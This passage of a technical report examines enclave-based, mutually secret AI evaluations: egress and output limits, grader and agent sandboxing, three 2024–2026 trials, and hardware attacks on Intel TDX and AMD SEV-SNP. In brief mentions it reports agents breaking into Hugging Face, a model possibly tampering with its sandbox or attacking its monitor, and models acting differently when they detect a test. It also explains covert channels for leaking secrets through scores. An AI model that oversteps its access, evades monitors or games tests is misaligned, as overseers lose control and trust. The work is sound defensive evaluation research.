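In the weights-inside arrangement, the program needs no network connection between the secrets' arrival and the result's release, so the parties can remove most outbound routes from the measured image. Trask and colleagues describe an operating system with its keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login disabled, whose applications can send messages out only in limited ways or not at all.

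In the key-inside arrangement, the program has to reach at least the provider's server. The image can include a list of permitted addresses and refuse all other connections. This filter has to be inside the enclave, because the host could change an outside firewall without affecting the measurement. Domain name lookups also have to be restricted, because a program that can look up any domain can put a secret in the name, and the lookup will carry it to whoever runs that domain. Using fixed IP addresses prevents this, but they stop working when the provider moves its servers.

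An address list limits where the program can send data, but not what data it sends. A faulty or malicious program could put the marking guide, which the provider should never see, into an ordinary request to the provider's server. Reviewers therefore have to check both how the program builds each request and where the request goes.

### Filtering logs and error messages

An error message can expose a whole prompt or an API key, and cloud machines commonly send error messages to a logging service run by the host. It is safer to release only messages from a fixed list, such as "answer 212 exceeded the length limit", than to search the full logs for known secrets before releasing them. A search would miss a prompt that the program had compressed, encoded or split across several lines. The full logs stay in the enclave and disappear when it shuts down.

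Restricting the program's output makes faults hard to diagnose. The parties can find most of them beforehand by running the same program, with full logging, on public prompts and an open-weight model. If a fault appears only with the real model, they have to agree on what further detail to release, or accept that the run has failed without a known cause.

### What a size limit protects

The parties can also limit how much data leaves in each run. This protects large secrets well but does little for small ones. GLM-5.1, which the think tank Pour Demain ran in an enclave, has about 744 billion parameters, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 744 GB. With a limit of 1 MB per run, a thief would need about 744,000 runs to get the whole model.

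The 1,200 prompts in the invented example are much smaller. At 100 tokens each and four bytes per token, they total 480 KB, so they would all fit in a single 1 MB result. An API key fits in one line, as does the key that decrypts the weights, which is typically 32 bytes long. Anyone who already has the encrypted weights, such as the host that stores them, needs only that key to decrypt all 744 GB.

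A stricter output format helps more than a general size limit. In the example, each of the twelve categories has 100 prompts, so its score can take 101 values, from 0 to 100 unsafe answers. If the program releases only these whole numbers in a fixed order, the most information it can send out is

12 × log₂(101) ≈ 80 bits,

or about ten bytes. The table gives the number of runs that a malicious program would need to send out each secret without compressing it.

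| Secret | Size | Runs at 1 MB each | Runs at twelve whole numbers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 744 billion parameters at one byte | 744 GB | 744,000 | About 74 billion |
| Weights, 8 billion parameters at half a byte | 4 GB | 4,000 | About 400 million |
| 1,200 prompts | 480 KB | 1 | About 48,000 |
| API key of 48 characters | 48 bytes | 1 | 5 |
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | 1 | 4 |

Restricting scores to whole numbers makes it harder for the program to leak a key. If it released each of the twelve scores as a standard 64-bit decimal, they would take up 96 bytes, and the program could hide either key in the last digits of plausible-looking results.

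Even the strictest useful output format can't protect a key for more than a few runs, so the parties have to keep keys away from the evaluation code. A separate loader can decrypt the weights and erase the key before that code starts, and an attested relay can hold the API key. Each party can also limit the number of runs by refusing to release its secret again.

The limit can differ by recipient, because the prompts must be kept from the provider and the weights from the evaluator. Trask and colleagues let the parties decide in advance whether one or both receive the result. If the provider gets only the twelve numbers, the evaluator can receive a larger report without putting the prompts at risk.

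Some valuable facts about a model are so small that limiting the size of the result cannot protect them. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues note that the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal the width of its internal layers. They think legal agreements could cover this risk, and that software might one day detect the systematic queries such an attack requires. Until then, a provider worried about revealing its model's architecture would want the evaluation program to use those scores only inside the enclave and leave them out of the result.

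A size limit is harder to apply to tests of a model's internals, because they can produce a lot of data. If one layer produces 5,000 activations per token, at two bytes each, a 100-token prompt generates 1 MB from that layer alone. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators analytical signals without the raw parameters, and an export process that would limit how much of the model anyone could extract. According to its abstract, the interface still has to be built and tested.

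### When the test code is itself secret

A provider that reads the evaluation code may learn how to do well on the test without seeing any prompts. Bucknall and colleagues describe a classifier whose owner knows the evaluator will measure only its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. The owner can raise that rate by making the classifier flag more of everything, which also produces more false alarms. Bucknall and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for ignoring this problem. One from 2023 let evaluators run many kinds of test on a private model, but the owner had to see and approve all the code. Two others, based on cryptographic proofs, also assumed that the owner could see the whole audit.

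The provider has the same difficulty with its model-serving code. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with the public model GPT-2 in which both sides signed all the code and the evaluator could see the model's full architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, but few providers would accept it for a model they sell.

The simplest way to keep a test secret is to use a public program, as TikTok's ManaTEE does, and put everything confidential in data files. This works well when scoring is simple. Schnabl and colleagues sort common safety benchmarks partly by whether the program compares a label, as in multiple-choice tests, or measures how similar two texts are. Publishing either kind of scoring rule doesn't reveal the questions. In the invented example, the prompts, the marking guide and the grading model's instructions are all data,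 so a public program would probably be enough.

Evaluators can use only methods the public program supports, and adding a new method makes it public. The program must treat the evaluator's files strictly as data. Some file formats can contain commands that run when a program opens them, which would let the evaluator bring in unreviewed code.

If the method has to stay secret, both parties can appoint a reviewer they trust to read the code. This reviewer needs less trust than an intermediary who runs the whole evaluation, because the reviewer never sees the prompts or weights. But the reviewer must understand both security and machine learning, may miss a well-hidden leak, and has to review every new version of the code. It may also be hard to find someone with those skills who has no ties to the large providers.

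Trask and colleagues propose restricting what the secret code can do. Even proprietary model code consists largely of elementary operations found in public libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which reveal nothing by themselves. The owner shows most of its code and blacks out the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can use the network. The evaluator can hide parts of its grading code in the same way, using a list of functions that also can't leak the provider's secrets.

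This idea is promising, but in the pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google did not have time to replace all its proprietary functions with open-source ones. Some code was therefore neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list, which the evaluator knew and accepted. The method also needs a strict output format, because hidden grading code can encode part of a secret in the twelve scores without network access.

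NVIDIA takes a more practical view in its discussion of companies that run a provider's model on their own private data. It says the parties usually don't need to read all of each other's source code and can agree on signed programs, measured builds, permitted network routes, logging rules and the conditions for key release. It accepts that sensitive cases may still need a source review or an outside audit. An evaluation in which each side distrusts the other seems to be such a case, at least for the code that enforces the network and output rules. That code contains no trade secrets, so both sides can read it, and the parts they keep secret can then run under the rules it enforces.

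### Graders that call an outside model

Evaluators often use a second language model to grade answers. If the evaluation program calls a grader on another company's servers, it sends that company the prompt, the answer and usually the relevant part of the marking guide in readable form. Over 1,200 calls, the grader's owner receives the entire test. The 1 MB limit on results does not prevent this, because the grading requests leave by a different route. If the tested provider also owns the grader, it receives the test that a weights-inside evaluation was meant to keep secret from it.

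An open-weight grader inside the enclave avoids this, which is why the manifest for the invented example includes one. It takes up GPU memory and may grade less accurately than the best proprietary model. The evaluator can measure the difference beforehand on public prompts. The evaluator could also use a proprietary grader that runs in its own attested enclave, if the grader's owner offers one and both parties have approved its software.

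The remaining option is to have people grade the answers after the run, which means that the answers have to leave the enclave.

### Agent tests that need tools or the internet

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. An agent test instead gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a task that may take hundreds of steps. Agent tests undermine code approval because the model writes new commands during the test, which neither party can review in advance.

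The model's commands therefore need their own sandbox inside the enclave, with no access to the weights, the marking guide or any keys. If the program keeps its API key in an environment variable and gives the model a command line on the same machine, the model can print the key with one short command, and the key may also appear in the transcript.

If the task needs a website or a software package, the parties can put copies inside the enclave. The model can then install packages from a local store and browse saved pages without sending anything out. This takes a lot of preparation, and the model may fail the task because a page it could reasonably use is missing. It may also detect that the environment is artificial and behave differently.

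Some tasks need the live internet, which weakens secrecy whatever filter is used. A model that searches the web for part of a question reveals that part to the search engine. Even a model that is only allowed to read web pages can send text out in the addresses it requests. The evaluator should assume that outsiders can learn these tasks, and use only ones it is willing to retire. An agent with internet access can also do damage. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

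Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer. They write that if a model tampered with its weights, its sandbox or the program testing it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. That seems too optimistic, because the launch measurement does not reflect later changes. A separate monitor would have to detect the tampering and shut the machine down, and the model might attack the monitor too.

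### Who gets to read the transcripts

From twelve scores, an evaluator can learn that a model gave unsafe answers in 9% of cases, but not why. The grader might have misread polite refusals, or one badly worded prompt might have confused the model. In an agent test, a failure caused by a broken tool can look like a lack of ability. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators also need deeper access to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness only sometimes appears in the model's written reasoning.

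Published designs differ on who can read the model's responses. Schnabl and colleagues release a single aggregate result. The general framework of Trask and colleagues also sends the evaluator only aggregate scores, but in their Gemini pilot, AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, decrypted the responses and had its staff grade them. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers.

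Releasing transcripts to the evaluator could leak only a little of the model's weights. In the invented example, 1,200 answers of up to 256 tokens, at four bytes per token, come to at most about 1.2 MB. That is slightly over the 1 MB limit but a negligible fraction of a large model. If the model is already on sale, the evaluator learns little that a paying customer couldn't.

The provider risks more if the model is unreleased or lacks safety training. The transcripts could reveal its abilities to competitors before launch, or contain a confidential system prompt or working instructions for a weapon. The model's full reasoning is even more valuable to a competitor, which could train its own model to imitate it. MINT Research describes a proposal from Apollo Research for testing models partway through training, which would require large amounts of this reasoning. Apollo would keep it on machines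 the developer controls and limit how fast data can leave. This reduces the developer's risk, but the evaluator would have to work on those machines, where it would be much harder to keep its methods private.

As a compromise, the parties could have the program release only the answers it marked unsafe, plus a random sample of the others, chosen with a seed that both sides fixed before the run. The evaluator could check the sample for unsafe answers that the grader missed. If the program marks 9% of the answers unsafe, it would release 108 transcripts plus a sample of, say, 50, or about 160 KB of text in total. The evaluator could also agree to delete the transcripts after a month, but the enclave cannot enforce that promise once the text has left.

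The program could instead release a short code for each answer, such as "refused", "unsafe" or "cut off". With eight possible codes, the 1,200 answers need 450 bytes. The codes give the evaluator much more information than twelve percentages and reveal none of the model's text, but 450 bytes could also hold fourteen copies of a decryption key. Releasing the codes is therefore safe only if the grading code has no access to the key.

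The provider may also want transcripts so that it can fix the failures. Each transcript contains a prompt, which the evaluator would have to retire after sharing it. In the example, the evaluator could share two unsafe answers from each category, along with their prompts. The provider would have 24 cases to study, and the evaluator would keep 1,176 prompts for the next test.

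## What the trials of 2024 to 2026 did and found

Three trials between 2024 and 2026 implemented parts of this arrangement on confidential GPUs. OpenMined ran a small test in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In 2026, two outside evaluators tested one of Google's Gemini models, and Pour Demain ran a far larger open-weight model with tools for inspecting its internals. All three trials placed the model's weights inside the enclave, so they give no direct evidence about placing only an API key there.

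### The 2024 test with GPT-2

OpenMined ran a trial to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation that used private material from both. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask and colleagues describe the trial as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. The trial used only public material. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

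Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of machines running a Datasite, the PySyft server that holds a private asset and controls its use. Each Datasite held the "real" asset and a mock version. The enclave was a separate confidential container on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. Before the three systems could communicate, staff had to change firewall rules to allow traffic between them, and both organisations had to approve each connection.

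A researcher from either side could then study the mock assets, write a test in Python and submit it with policies on the code's inputs, outputs and the conditions for running it. Reviewers at both organisations read the code and policies and signed their approval. A shared log recorded every action. The enclave received the two assets over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

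Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

Half an hour is probably close to the minimum review time, because the reviewers were looking at a short test of a public model and a mistake would not have harmed them. Someone protecting real weights would read the code far more slowly. OpenMined also meant to judge the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to get permission for the pilot, but Trask and colleagues give no figure.

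The participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is encrypted without displaying the certificates. The test also left the model's architecture visible. To hide it, OpenMined proposed deferred execution, in which a researcher writes instructions for a model without having its code, and the enclave carries them out later.

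### How the Gemini pilot worked

Isaac and colleagues announced the second trial on 27 August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and inexpensive. AVERI tested it first, using prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts. Any customer could already query the model through Google's API, so Google's secrets were the weights and the code that runs them. The enclave let the evaluators run their prompts without sending them through that API.

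OpenMined again supplied PySyft. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues describe its workflow in seven steps:

1. The provider prepares its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts a GPU enclave, with PySyft in its image, and pays for it.
3. Each side opens a Python notebook and uses PySyft to request an attestation report.
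4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its asset for the other to test against. If the model has a standard interface, the provider can simply name it.
5. Each side uploads its private assets and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side receives the other's code, along with evidence from the syft-restrict tool that the hidden parts call only permitted functions. It then approves or rejects the code.
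7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

In this order, the secrets enter the enclave before the two sides have approved each other's code. In its summary of AVERI's own report on the pilot, which Carly Tryens wrote, MINT Research puts the approval first. Uploading first can be safe only if PySyft reliably blocks any code that lacks both approvals. The launch measurement can show that the agreed version of PySyft is running, but PySyft itself has to enforce the approvals. A flaw in how it isolates code, like the one GitLab's advisory describes in earlier versions, would therefore be serious.

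The pilot's enclave was a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and one H100 GPU. The weights arrived uncompressed over an encrypted connection. Google's model-serving program ran the model and communicated through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using the network.

Google has not published the size of Flash-Lite, but the GPU's 80 GB of memory gives a rough upper limit. If all the weights were in that memory, the model had fewer than 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, or fewer than 80 billion at one byte each. Both figures are small compared with the largest current models, so the participants' description of the model as "frontier-class" seems generous.

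### The AVERI and Singapore runs

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons working groups, which included AVERI representatives, had defined each hazard and the criteria for a violation. Data providers produced the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups.

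AVERI's staff graded the answers, so no outside grading model received the prompts, but AVERI handled both prompts and answers in readable form. MLCommons therefore relied on the enclave to keep its prompts from Google, and on AVERI's discretion for everything else.

The Singapore institute's prompts were designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. A national institute has a good reason to write such prompts itself, since a general benchmark may not cover local languages, laws or sources of tension. Trask and colleagues give few other details of this run. The equipment and procedure they describe are those of the test with AVERI.

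Trask and colleagues do not report scores for either run, the number of prompts, the running time or the hours of engineering work. AVERI's findings went to Google in a confidential report. Trask and colleagues also call the benchmark version 1.0 in one place and version 1.4 in another, so readers cannot be sure which hazard definitions AVERI applied. Publishing a manifest with the benchmark's version and hash would have settled this without revealing any prompts.

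The missing scores limit what outsiders can learn. Google and its partners justify the arrangement partly because models can score too well on questions they have already seen. One way to check Gemini for this would be to compare its scores on the reserve prompts and AILuminate's public ones, using the same graders. If the two sets were equally difficult, a clearly better score on the public prompts would suggest contamination. Trask and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results show that the procedure can be completed with a commercial model, but not whether using secret prompts changes how the model is assessed.

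The engineering effort is also hard to judge. Trask and colleagues say that the pilot needed close coordination between the organisations. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, now that confidential hardware runs at nearly full speed. They cite the 2024 test for this, but it did not time any legal work. The pilot also had a software problem. Google did not manage to replace some proprietary functions, which left some of its code closed to inspection. A provider with a bigger or more unusual model could find this harder still.

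OpenMined has also worked on other practical problems, including how to connect organisations without opening new holes in their firewalls (the 2024 test did open some) and how to keep different versions of the software compatible when each organisation updates on its own schedule. OpenMined thinks academic work on privacy has largely overlooked such problems. These problems probably explain part of the two years between a test with GPT-2 and one with a commercial model.

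### What the hardware enforced and what the parties accepted

The protection in the pilot came partly from encryption and hardware, and partly from agreements and trust in Google's code and services, although the participants describe the pilot as providing cryptographic guarantees.

| Aim | Enforced by hardware or cryptography | Accepted on trust or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google cannot read the prompts | Encrypted connections and protected memory | Google's uninspected code does not copy them out |
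| The evaluators cannot read the weights | Encrypted connections and protected memory | Google's review of the evaluation code finds any leak |
| The enclave runs the expected software | A signed measurement | Google's service checks the report correctly, and the system image matches its published source |
| The model is the one on sale | No check described | Google supplies the same weights |
| MLCommons' prompts stay private | The enclave withholds them from Google | AVERI does not disclose them |
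| Google learns only what AVERI reports | Only AVERI can decrypt the answers | AVERI decides what to include |

The uninspected code, which AVERI knowingly accepted, is the most serious weakness for an evaluator. The model server used a local socket, so it needed no network connection to answer prompts. This may have reduced the risk, but Trask and colleagues do not say whether the image prevented the server from opening a network connection.

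The system image was also a problem. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the operating system in Confidential Space, and an outside party has validated its build process. But each build uses a private signing key as an input, so nobody without that key can produce an identical image, and outsiders cannot independently confirm that the published source code produced the system AVERI used.

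Trask and colleagues set a stricter standard in their general description of the method. Anyone should be able to rebuild every layer above the chip maker's firmware, and each participant should check the attestation report without relying on a central service. The pilot met neither requirement, as they acknowledge later in the report. The operating system's builds were not reproducible, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

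The pilot reduced the risk that prompts would pass by accident from an API log into a training set, since they never went through Google's ordinary servers. But it gave AVERI much less protection against deliberate copying by Google than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests, because Google controlled the uninspected code, the attestation service and the physical machine. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google tried to copy the prompts.

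### The term "double-blind"

In their announcement, Isaac and colleagues use "double-blind" to mean that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts. The term has a different meaning in medical trials, where it usually means that neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them know who received the treatment and who received a placebo, so that their expectations don't influence the results.

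The Gemini pilot was not double-blind in the medical sense, because AVERI's graders knew which company's model they were testing. A grader who expected the model to be safe or unsafe could have judged borderline answers accordingly. AVERI could have prevented this by mixing in answers from other models and hiding from the graders which model produced each answer. The enclave would have allowed this, but it does not blind the graders by itself. "Mutual secrecy", a term Trask and colleagues also use, describes the arrangement more accurately.

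OpenMined now describes the 2024 test as a trial of double-blind evaluation, too. The original account used more modest terms, such as "mutual confidentiality" and "mutual privacy". OpenMined makes clear that the 2024 assets were public, so the test did not meet the central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. The claim to be first rests on that difference.

Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI, had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space. They make a narrower claim for their own pilot, which they believe was the first to provide mutual secrecy between one organisation's frontier-class proprietary weights and another organisation's closed benchmark.

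The announcements also differ on how well the older methods worked. Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential, and they present the enclave as an additional safeguard. According to OpenMined, every earlier evaluation forced one side to risk its secret, which made some people doubt benchmark results. Both accounts can be true if the contracts held but outsiders could not confirm it. In that case, the enclave's main benefit is better evidence that the prompts stayed private, so the weaknesses in its attestation matter more.

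### Pour Demain's trial with access to a model's internals

The Gemini evaluators could only send prompts and read answers. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company, Tinfoil, provided the enclave for Pour Demain's trial, say that auditors can find many failures only by looking inside the model. Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain had been working on "grey-box" evaluations, which let an auditor examine some of a model's internal workings without receiving a copy of the model.

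Pour Demain's design offers the auditor four operations:

- Activation capture copies a layer's activations. An auditor could use them to look for signs that the model recognises a test.
- Representation steering changes those values while the model is running, so that the auditor can see how its answers change.
- Expert-routing analysis applies to models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. It records which ones the model chose.
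- Input gradients measure how strongly each part of the prompt influences the output.

The auditor gets this limited access through a fixed testing program, while access and egress controls restrict and monitor the data the auditor exports. In principle, the auditor could ask what happens in a given layer of the model and get an answer without being able to download the weights. Pour Demain demonstrated the control layer in the trial. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not say how much data the auditor could export or whether the controls ever blocked a request.

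The export limit largely determines whether a provider could accept the design. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example wants to know how often the model recognises the 1,200 prompts as a test. If each prompt produces about 1 MB of activations in one layer, exporting them all would release 1.2 GB. The evaluator could instead run a small detector on the activations inside the enclave and export one two-byte score per prompt, or 2.4 KB in total. This suits an evaluator who already knows what to look for, but an auditor who is still exploring would want the activations themselves.

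The trial ran GLM-5.1 on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Pour Demain inspected the model with vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute that works with vLLM, a common program for running language models. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so there was no secret model to protect, and McCann-Sayles and Verma don't mention any model provider taking part. The trial therefore shows that existing inspection tools can work on a very large model in an enclave, but not which operations or export limits a commercial provider would agree to.

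### What confidential mode costs in speed

Pour Demain measured a slowdown of 33 to 38% when it used vllm-lens in confidential mode, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma. Their text gives this range for GLM-5.1, but their table lists 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and 38.3% for an unnamed model. Tinfoil sells the platform, so it has an interest in showing that the slowdown is manageable, but its post includes the measurements needed to identify its source.

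The cause is how the processor and the GPU work together. When a language model runs, the processor sends the GPU hundreds of instructions for each token, one after another. To save time, vLLM normally uses a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence once. After that, the processor sends one instruction per token, and the GPU replays the recording.

vllm-lens cannot use this shortcut. It attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. When the GPU replays a recording, it repeats only its own operations, so the hooks never run. vllm-lens therefore has to switch off the recordings and use "eager" execution, in which the processor sends every instruction separately.

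Eager execution is slower on any machine, but confidential mode widens the gap because the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU adds a delay. This delay occurs hundreds of times per token in eager mode, compared with a few times when a recording is used.

The times in the table are for the unnamed model. The last column gives the slowdown for GLM-5.1 where McCann-Sayles and Verma report one.

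| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time | Slowdown | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs, no vllm-lens | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 0.049 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Eager, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 0.525 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Eager, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 0.601 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The second row isolates the effect of eager execution. Confidential mode slows the model by 33.1% even without hooks, so the hooks add at most about five percentage points. They may add less, because with confidential mode off, the run with vllm-lens was slightly faster than the one without it, which suggests that the measurements vary by a percent or two.

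The percentages compare eager execution inside and outside confidential mode, so they leave out the larger slowdown from eager execution itself, which had already made the model about three and a half times slower. An auditor who moved from an ordinary fast run to vllm-lens in an enclave would wait nearly five times as long, mostly because of the inspection tool. At the same proportions, a set of prompts that normally took 25 minutes would take about 88 minutes with the tool and 122 minutes with the tool in an enclave.

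McCann-Sayles and Verma think the software could recover some of this time by running only the inspected layers in eager mode and using recordings for the rest. Nobody had done this for vllm-lens at the time of the trial. NVIDIA describes a related change that lets SGLang, another program for running models, use recordings for parts of a job that previously ran without them. The idea therefore seems practical, although an auditor inspecting every layer would gain little from it.

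For ordinary use without inspection tools, NVIDIA's own measurements on its newer B300 GPUs are close to Tinfoil's figure of 5 to 7%. NVIDIA ran the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 with confidential mode on and off, at 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, each GPU produced 2.0 to 7.5% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss was 1.0 to 3.6%.

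NVIDIA explains that each piece of work sent to the GPU adds security overhead, so many small pieces incur more overhead than a few large ones. That fits both the lower losses with long prompts and Pour Demain's results. It does not fully explain why the loss for short prompts grew from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128, even though the GPU had more to do each time. Attestation does not contribute to these losses, because it normally happens once, at the start.

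The two PySyft trials did not measure overhead. Reports on both trials cite a figure below 5%, taken from earlier publications. The available estimates for ordinary use therefore come mainly from companies that sell confidential hardware or hosting. These estimates agree fairly well, and even a slowdown twice as large would matter little in an evaluation that takes weeks to negotiate.

### The three trials compared

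| | OpenMined, 2024 | Gemini pilot, 2026 | Pour Demain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real secrets | None | Google's weights and some of its code; MLCommons' and Singapore's prompts | No secret weights |
| Model | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size unpublished | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters |
| GPUs | One type, H100; number not given | One H100 | Eight H200s |
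| Access | Answers, with the architecture visible | Answers only | Answers and selected internals |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services; either party could also use them | Google's services | Both parties in the design; no check by a provider described |

The Gemini pilot is the most informative about trust between organisations, because it was the only trial in which both sides could have lost something of value. But the evaluator also depended more on the other side to check the enclave than in any other trial. In 2024, companies with no stake in the result owned the services that checked the attestation, although there was nothing to steal. An evaluator planning a similar test could reasonably ask the provider to use its real weights and to supply an attestation report that the evaluator can verify without the provider's help.

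After Pour Demain's trial, it is hard to argue that enclaves are too small or too slow for large models. But nobody has yet demonstrated a provider giving an outside auditor this kind of access to secret weights. Providers may be reluctant more because of what activations and gradients reveal than because of speed, and a trial on public weights cannot test that.

Trask and colleagues want to extend the Gemini method to clusters of many machines, since the largest models now exceed a trillion parameters. Google's Confidential Space allows only one GPU per machine, so even a model the size of GLM-5.1 would need such a cluster there, or a change of policy. They also plan to hide the model's architecture through deferred execution, which OpenMined had already proposed after its test with GPT-2.

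## How the hardware guarantee can fail

All three trials relied on the processor to keep the host out of the enclave. Researchers have since bypassed that protection on the main Intel and AMD server processors, and the attacks differ mostly in the access they need. Some only require observing the enclave from the host's software. Others require changing the system software or firmware, and a few require opening the server and attaching a device to its memory. The host has all of this access, and the evaluator and the model provider have none unless one of them is also the host.

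### Watching from the host's software

The host cannot read an enclave's encrypted memory, but it manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the enclave. It can therefore observe which parts of memory the enclave uses, and in what order. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used this side channel to recover the text of prompts sent to a language model on Intel TDX, in an attack they call TDXRay. The leak comes from the tokenizer, which looks up each piece of a prompt in a table. Anyone can find out how the table is organised, so the sequence of lookups reveals the text. According to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on a possible defence, the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several families of models.

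TDXRay needed no equipment, only control of the host's system software, and it worked on all three generations of Xeon processor that Hornetz and colleagues tested. Confidential mode on the GPU doesn't help, because the CPU tokenizes the prompt before the GPU receives anything. The team notified Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025. Intel's threat model, its list of the attacks TDX is meant to withstand, leaves out side channels of this kind.

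A copy that is 90% right is probably about as damaging to an evaluator as an exact one, because training on it would still expose a model to the test. The demonstration did not involve the weights. In the key-inside arrangement, the provider's servers tokenize the prompts for the model under test, but a grading model inside the enclave uses its own tokenizer on the answers and the marking guide.

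Evaluators can defend against this attack better than most users can. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens whose memory accesses look the same whatever the text. It is slower, but they consider the delay acceptable, and evaluations are rarely urgent. The enclave can also monitor for the unusual number of page faults (interruptions that occur when a program tries to use a blocked part of memory) that TDXRay causes. A lasting fix would require Intel to change how its caches work.

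The attacker also has to locate the tokenizer's table first, by running text it chooses through the model. An evaluation enclave accepts prompts only from the evaluator, which should make this harder. *OTRO* notes that the table's location stays the same until the program restarts, so parties that rehearse with public prompts would be wise to restart the program before the real test.

Side channels can also expose keys. AMD describes PowerHooK, an attack that extracts parts of an encryption key from SEV-SNP machines by measuring their power use. AMD says that PowerHooK exploits known weaknesses in a new way, and that SEV-SNP already supports a configuration that addresses it.

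### Changing the system software

A host that interferes with the machine can gain much more than one that only watches. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which the host corrupts the routing of messages inside an AMD chip, so that the chip's secure processor fails to set up the protection around enclaves. The host can then read and change everything in an enclave's memory and forge attestation reports. According to the researchers' website, the attack works every time and needs no physical access. They confirmed it on AMD's Zen 5 processors, and AMD has also listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

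*StackWarp* (2026) describes an attack on the integrity of SEV-SNP rather than its secrecy. The host alters what the enclave does by changing the stack pointer, a value that a program uses to keep track of its work. In an evaluation, the host might change the twelve scores or make the approved program print a key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report that AMD has responded to StackWarp and similar attacks with updates that also raise the version numbers in its attestation reports.

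New attacks keep appearing. The Hacker News (2026) describes Mior and Skyfall, two attacks from ETH Zurich on AMD's EPYC server processors. Both need control of the hypervisor, and Mior also needs control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August 2026, but planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior only in December. In September the same outlet reported DDRop, an attack on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

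Most of these examples involve AMD, but Intel's software also has flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reviews the code that isolates TDX virtual machines. The reviewers found bugs, wrote demonstration exploits, and used the code to test how well Google's Gemini could find vulnerabilities.

Some attacks exploit a gap in what the attestation covers. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain small programs that the operating system runs. The BadAML attack uses these tables to insert the host's code into the enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says that Google Cloud supplies the tables through an unmeasured channel and publishes no signed reference values for them.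 If so, Google could add a back door without changing the firmware whose measurement it publishes. An evaluator testing a Google model on Google's cloud should ask how the agreed image handles these tables.

### Attaching a device to the memory

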